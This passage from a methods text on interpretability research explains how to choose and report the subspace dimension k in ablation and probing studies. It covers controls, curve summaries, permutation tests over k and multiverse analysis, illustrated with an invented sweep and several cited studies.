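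Subtracting the control may also understate the effect at large k. At k = 32, the control has already removed 62% of the accuracy, so only 38% remains for the concept to affect. If general damage and the loss of the concept act independently, a fairer measure is

(effect − control) / (1 − control),

which gives 0.09, 0.34, 0.58, 0.57, 0.49 and 0.21. The peak is still at k = 4, but k = 8 is now almost level with it, and the result at k = 32 no longer looks negligible. Independence is a strong assumption, so the simple difference is a reasonable default, but the analyst should choose between them before seeing the results.

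A short report of this sweep could read: "Ablation did more damage than the variance-matched control from k = 2 to k = 16, by at least 0.33. The difference was 0.55 at k = 4, our preregistered dimension. At k = 32, the control did nearly as much damage as the ablation." This gives the size of the effect, the range of dimensions in which it holds, and a dimension at which it nearly disappears.

### Summaries of a curve

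Studies that compare many concepts or models often have to reduce each curve to one number. The area under the curve averages the result over k. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling of k gets equal weight. For the excess in the invented sweep, the average over the five doublings is

(0.21 + 0.44 + 0.525 + 0.42 + 0.21) / 5 ≈ 0.36,

where each term is the mean of two neighbouring values. A subspace with an excess of 0.36 at every k would have the same area, so the area hides the peak and the collapse. It also depends on the scale and the range. On a linear axis, the interval from 16 to 32 takes up more than half of the width, and the average falls to 0.32. If the sweep continued to k = 64 and the excess there were zero, the logarithmic average would fall to 0.31. Two areas are comparable only if the studies used the same range and the same scale.

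The saturation dimension measures how soon a curve gets close to its best value, but it can depend heavily on what counts as close. In the invented sweep, the effect reaches 80% of its maximum at k = 4, 90% at k = 16 and 95% at k = 32. The excess reaches all three thresholds at k = 4, so its saturation dimension is more stable, but it doesn't show that the excess falls afterwards.

A third option is to give the range of k over which a claim holds. For example, the excess is at least 0.3 from k = 2 to k = 16, and at least 0.5 only at k = 4 and k = 8. This is usually the most useful summary because readers can check whether the claim covers the k they intend to use. However, the range depends on the threshold and doesn't show how strong the result is within it.

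Grozavescu and Girolami measured how far such an edge can move. They compared two ways of finding a hidden direction in data with p variables and n samples. One searches a small subspace known to contain the direction, while the other estimates a subspace with PCA and then searches within it. For each method, they found the weakest signal at which it located the direction to within a chosen angle. The ratio of the two signal strengths rises with n/p², and the preferred method changes where the ratio crosses 1.

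| Allowed error in the angle | n/p² at the crossing | Samples at the crossing for p = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.20 | about 19,700 |
| 15° | 0.60 | about 9,800 |
| 20° | 0.30 | about 4,900 |

All three angles are reasonable definitions of success, yet the crossing moves by a factor of four. The growth rate of the ratio hardly changed. It rose roughly as (n/p²) to the power of 0.14 or 0.15 under each criterion. This slow growth is also why the crossing is so sensitive. If a curve grows as x to the power 0.15, raising it by 23% moves its crossing by a factor of

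1.23^(1/0.15) ≈ 4.

A saturation dimension on a plateau is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. In the invented sweep, raising the threshold from 0.60 (reached at k = 4) to 0.64 (reached at k = 16) quadruples the saturation dimension. The best protection is to report the dimension for two or three thresholds. If the dimensions differ widely, the curve has no clear point of saturation.

### False positives across k

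Testing several values of k raises the chance of at least one false positive. For eight independent tests at the 5% level, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%, and it is usually lower if the tests are correlated. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by requiring p < 0.05/8 ≈ 0.006 at each k, but this is stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated.

A permutation test on the maximum over k takes the correlation into account. The analyst proceeds as follows.

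1. Compute the result at every k and record the largest, T.
2. Shuffle the concept's labels, refit the subspaces, and repeat the entire sweep with its controls. Record the largest result.
3. Repeat the second step B times, and count the b shuffles whose maximum is at least T.
4. The p-value is (1 + b) / (1 + B).

For example, if 11 of 999 shuffles reach T, the p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. Each shuffle applies to all values of k at once, so the shuffled curves have the same kind of correlation between neighbouring values as the real one. The correction would leave the p-value unchanged if the eight results always rose and fell together, and would be about as strict as Bonferroni if they were independent.

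Before taking the maximum, the analyst should put the results on a common scale by subtracting the shuffled mean at each k and dividing by the shuffled standard deviation at that k. Suppose the excess under shuffled labels has a standard deviation of 0.02 at k = 4 and 0.08 at k = 32. Without this scaling, the largest shuffled values would mostly come from k = 32, and a real excess of 0.10 at k = 4 could go unnoticed even though it is five standard deviations above zero.

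The shuffling should preserve the structure of the data. If each prompt appears in two versions, one with the concept and one without, the analyst should swap labels only within pairs. Prompts written from the same template may also have to be shuffled as a group. A small p-value then shows that the labels matter at some k. The variance-matched control is still needed, because a subspace fitted to real labels may capture more variance than one fitted to shuffled labels.

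The same problem arises whenever a study reports the best of several layers. Kazei compares the highest accuracy across 29 layers with the best of four classifiers that see only the question. He points out that the expected difference would be slightly positive even if the activations held no extra information, because a maximum over 29 layers has more chances to benefit from noise than a maximum over four classifiers. A sweep over six values of k at 29 layers has 174 combinations, and if a study reports the best one, its permutation test should take the maximum over all 174.

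The headline result needs no correction if the analyst fixed its k in advance or chose it on separate data. The rest of the curve is then descriptive, and readers can use it to judge whether the headline value is typical.

### k among other choices

The dimension is rarely the only debatable choice. An analyst also picks a layer, a token position, a way of centring the activations and a value to replace the ablated component. Six values of k, three layers, two ways of centring and two replacement values already make 72 versions of the same study.

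Psychologists have developed methods for this situation. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) recommends running every reasonable combination of choices and showing all the results. The paper reanalyses a study that linked the menstrual cycle to religious and political attitudes. The p-values varied widely with decisions such as which days to count as fertile and which participants to exclude.

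*Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) adds a standard plot and a test. The plot sorts the estimates from smallest to largest, and a panel underneath marks the choices that produced each one. If the marks for k = 1 cluster at the low end, for instance, the result depends on k. The test checks whether the whole set of estimates could have arisen by chance, by comparing a summary, such as the median estimate or the number of significant ones, with the same summary in shuffled data.

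Sorting the results of a dimension sweep by size breaks up the order of k, so it helps to draw a second plot with k on the horizontal axis and one line for each combination of the other choices. If the lines have the same shape, k has much the same effect whatever the other choices are. If they cross, a sweep at one layer is a poor guide to the next layer.

Both methods depend on which versions count as reasonable, and an analyst can easily lengthen that list by adding values of k. In the invented sweep, the excess is at least 0.3 at four of six values of k. Adding k = 64, 128 and 256, where the excess would be close to zero, lowers the share to four of nine. The result now seems to fail more often than it succeeds, although nothing about the concept has changed. The analyst should therefore justify the upper end of the range, for example by stopping where the control removes half of the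 model's accuracy. The four successes are also not independent pieces of evidence, since they come from the same data and overlapping subspaces.

### Flat curves

A flat curve may mean that a few dimensions are enough, or that the sweep started at too high a dimension to show the rise. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, derives where the rise should end for one kind of data. He assumes that each document mixes K topics in different proportions. The proportions add up to 1, so K − 1 numbers describe a mixture completely. An embedding (a vector that represents a text) then needs r = K − 1 dimensions. Under his model any further coordinates are zero, so distances between documents stay the same for every larger r.

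Below that point, some documents with different mixes of topics get the same embedding. Suppose there are three topics and the embedding keeps only the share of topic 1. A document that is half topic 1 and half topic 2 then looks identical to one that is half topic 1 and half topic 3. A researcher who used this embedding to control for topic would leave some topic differences uncontrolled, however long the documents were.

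The number of topics, K, is rarely known, so Freyaldenhoven sets r = 50 for descriptions of 363 metropolitan areas, which is enough for up to 51 topics under his model. We would learn nothing about how many dimensions the texts need from a sweep that began at r = 50. Real embeddings fit the theory only approximately. Word2Vec uses the logarithms of the quantities in the derivation, which generally spreads the content over more dimensions. In two simulated examples, the first K − 1 directions held 88% and 91% of the total eigenvalue weight. We should therefore expect the curve to be nearly flat above K − 1, with a small rise or some added noise.

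Even a nearly flat curve can vary enough to matter for a small effect. Kazei's classifiers predicted, among other things, whether a small model would refuse a question or confidently give a wrong answer. He used 16 principal components in the main analysis, then tried 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 and marked 16 on the plot. For each prediction task, peak accuracy varied by at most 5 percentage points, and he concludes that choosing 16 is not driving his results.

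That conclusion is stronger for some results than for others, because Kazei's main measure is the margin over a classifier that sees only the question. This baseline does not use the components, so any change in accuracy changes the margin by the same amount. In Qwen3-1.7B, the margin for telling refusals from wrong answers was 7.4 points and would stay positive even if accuracy fell by 5 points. The margin for predicting correct answers was only 2.4 points, so a 5-point change in accuracy could eliminate it or triple it. Kazei treats this smaller margin as within the noise. A plot of the margin against k would show its stability more directly than a plot of accuracy.

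Another measurement in the same study varied substantially with subspace dimension. Kazei found a single sparse autoencoder feature that could make the model begin its answer like a refusal, and measured how much of the feature's direction lay inside the classifiers' subspaces. The table also gives the chance level, √(k/d), for d = 2,048.

| Components | Largest cosine with the feature | Chance level |
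|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| about 60 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 549 (all the examples) | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Adding more components barely improves the classifier's accuracy, but the subspace captures more and more of a direction that affects behaviour. If an analyst chose to ablate 16 dimensions because the accuracy curve was flat, most of that direction would remain, so the sweep has to use the measure that the conclusion is about.

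### A stable sign over a short range

Some sweeps only need to show that an effect keeps the same sign across dimensions. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations that mattered most for each of a model's predictions. When they replaced these activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted the next token better. They suspected that the reconstruction leaves out content that interferes with the prediction.

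To test this, they split the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction into the part inside a k-dimensional subspace of directions to which the prediction is locally sensitive and the part outside it. They then added each part back separately. The table shows the change in the model's loss, where a negative number is an improvement.

| k | Inside part added back | Outside part added back |
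|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.111 | +0.330 |
| 2 | −0.113 | +0.338 |
| 4 | −0.128 | +0.351 |

The signs are the same at all three values and hold in over 99% of the text batches. This answers the worry that a single direction is too narrow to separate helpful from harmful content. The sizes also change little, by about 15% for the inside part and 6% for the outside part.

However, the pattern cannot hold for every k. At k = d, the inside part is the whole difference, so adding it back restores the original activation. The original activations had a loss about 0.20 higher than the reconstructions, so the effect of the inside part must rise from −0.128 at k = 4 to about +0.20 at k = d, changing sign somewhere in between. The claim therefore applies only to small subspaces. Checking the endpoint requires no extra computation here, since both losses are already known.

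Zeng and colleagues also use k for the number of features the autoencoder may activate at once, and the value of this k does affect their main finding. They tested values between 48 and 72, and the reconstruction outperformed the original activations only at 56 and above. When a study has two adjustable dimensions, researchers need to state which one they varied.

### Curves that rise with k

Sweeps over a wider range usually show a rise followed by a plateau. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted a subspace for each of 57 exam subjects, made up of directions that describe how a model transforms an activation from one layer to the next. They measured how often a subject's nearest neighbour came from the same broad category, such as the humanities, and how often at least one of its three nearest neighbours was also close in meaning. The rates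 expected by chance are 0.24 and 0.16 at every subspace dimension k.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Close in meaning | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Kayal and Dashti's conclusion that one direction is not enough holds for the second measure, which starts close to chance. On the first measure, however, a single direction already places about 25 of the 57 subjects next to another from the same category, compared with 14 by chance. The small dips in the curves mean little, since the fall from 0.72 to 0.68 at k = 70 is a difference of about two subjects.

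They use k = 50 for their main results, a value they chose from this sweep on Qwen2.5-3B. They then applied it to six other models, which provides a partial check on the choice. Those six models average 0.70 and 0.73 on the two measures, close to Qwen2.5-3B's 0.72 and 0.75. So there is little sign that the choice inflated the results, although all seven models were tested on the same subjects.

The sweep would be easier to interpret if it went beyond k = 100, a limit that Kayal and Dashti set when fitting the directions, since the activations have 2,048 dimensions. It would also help to compare their subspaces with ordinary principal components of the same activations, which they note they did not do. If those components gave the same curve, the plateau would reflect the topics' activations in general rather than how the model transforms them.

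A rising curve is a bigger problem when a study compares objects of different sizes. Shen and colleagues predicted a model's activations from several blocks of features, then removed one block at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. The word-meaning block has 100 dimensions, while the acoustic block has 25. To test how much size matters, they used the speech model wav2vec2-base and reduced the word-meaning block to its leading principal components.

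| Components kept | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the word block's contribution | 29% | 57% | 100% |

Cutting the word block to the size of the acoustic block removes over two fifths of its contribution. Shen and colleagues therefore advise caution in ranking the blocks, and give more weight to comparisons of the same block across models. Dividing each contribution by the number of dimensions would not solve the problem, because it would favor short blocks. The first 10 components contribute 2.9% each, the next 15 about 1.9% each, and the last 75 about 0.6% each.

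They also ran a control that shuffled a block's rows instead of removing the block, which keeps the number of inputs the same. The results closely matched those from removal, so the prediction did not get worse merely because it had fewer inputs. The control does not make a 100-dimensional block comparable to a 25-dimensional one, though. That comparison requires curves for both blocks over the same range of k. Even then, the components that vary most among the words may not be the ones that best predict the activations, so a different choice of 25 dimensions could retain more than 57%.

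### The cost of a sweep and when a few values suffice

The number of runs grows quickly, mainly because of the controls. Testing 13 values of k, each with one target subspace, 20 random subspaces and 20 variance-matched ones, takes 533 ablation runs, and repeating them on five resamples takes 2,665. Testing six values with five controls of each kind on three resamples takes only 198. A sensible compromise is to start with the small version, then add controls and intermediate values of k where the conclusion changes. Methods that train a new subspace for each k need much more compute than PCA, so a full permutation test may be impractical for them.

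Dozens of curves from a sweep can make the main result hard to find, and a large appendix gives an author more room to pick a favourable example. Publishing one main curve and storing the rest with the code mostly avoids both problems.

A few values suffice when theory fixes the dimension. Linear erasure of a concept with c classes needs at most c − 1 dimensions, so testing c − 2, c − 1 and a larger value is more informative than a long grid. Likewise, an experiment that exchanges two known directions has k = 2 by definition.

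If the claim concerns only the presence or sign of an effect, it is reasonable to test at least the headline k, half of it and twice it, each with its controls. In the invented sweep, a study at k = 4 would also have tested 2 and 8 and found an excess of at least 0.33 each time, which would have supported its result. A study at k = 16 would also have tested 8 and 32 and found that the excess fell from 0.50 to 0.08, which would have shown that its result was fragile.

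Three values are too few to support claims about the shape of the curve, such as where it saturates or whether one concept needs more dimensions than another. Even five may not be enough. Grozavescu and Girolami searched in five dimensions from 2 to 32 to see how the required signal strength depends on dimension. A power law, a logarithm and a straight line fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81. They could therefore show that dimension matters, but they couldn't determine the form of the relationship and had no sound basis for predicting the result at k = 100.
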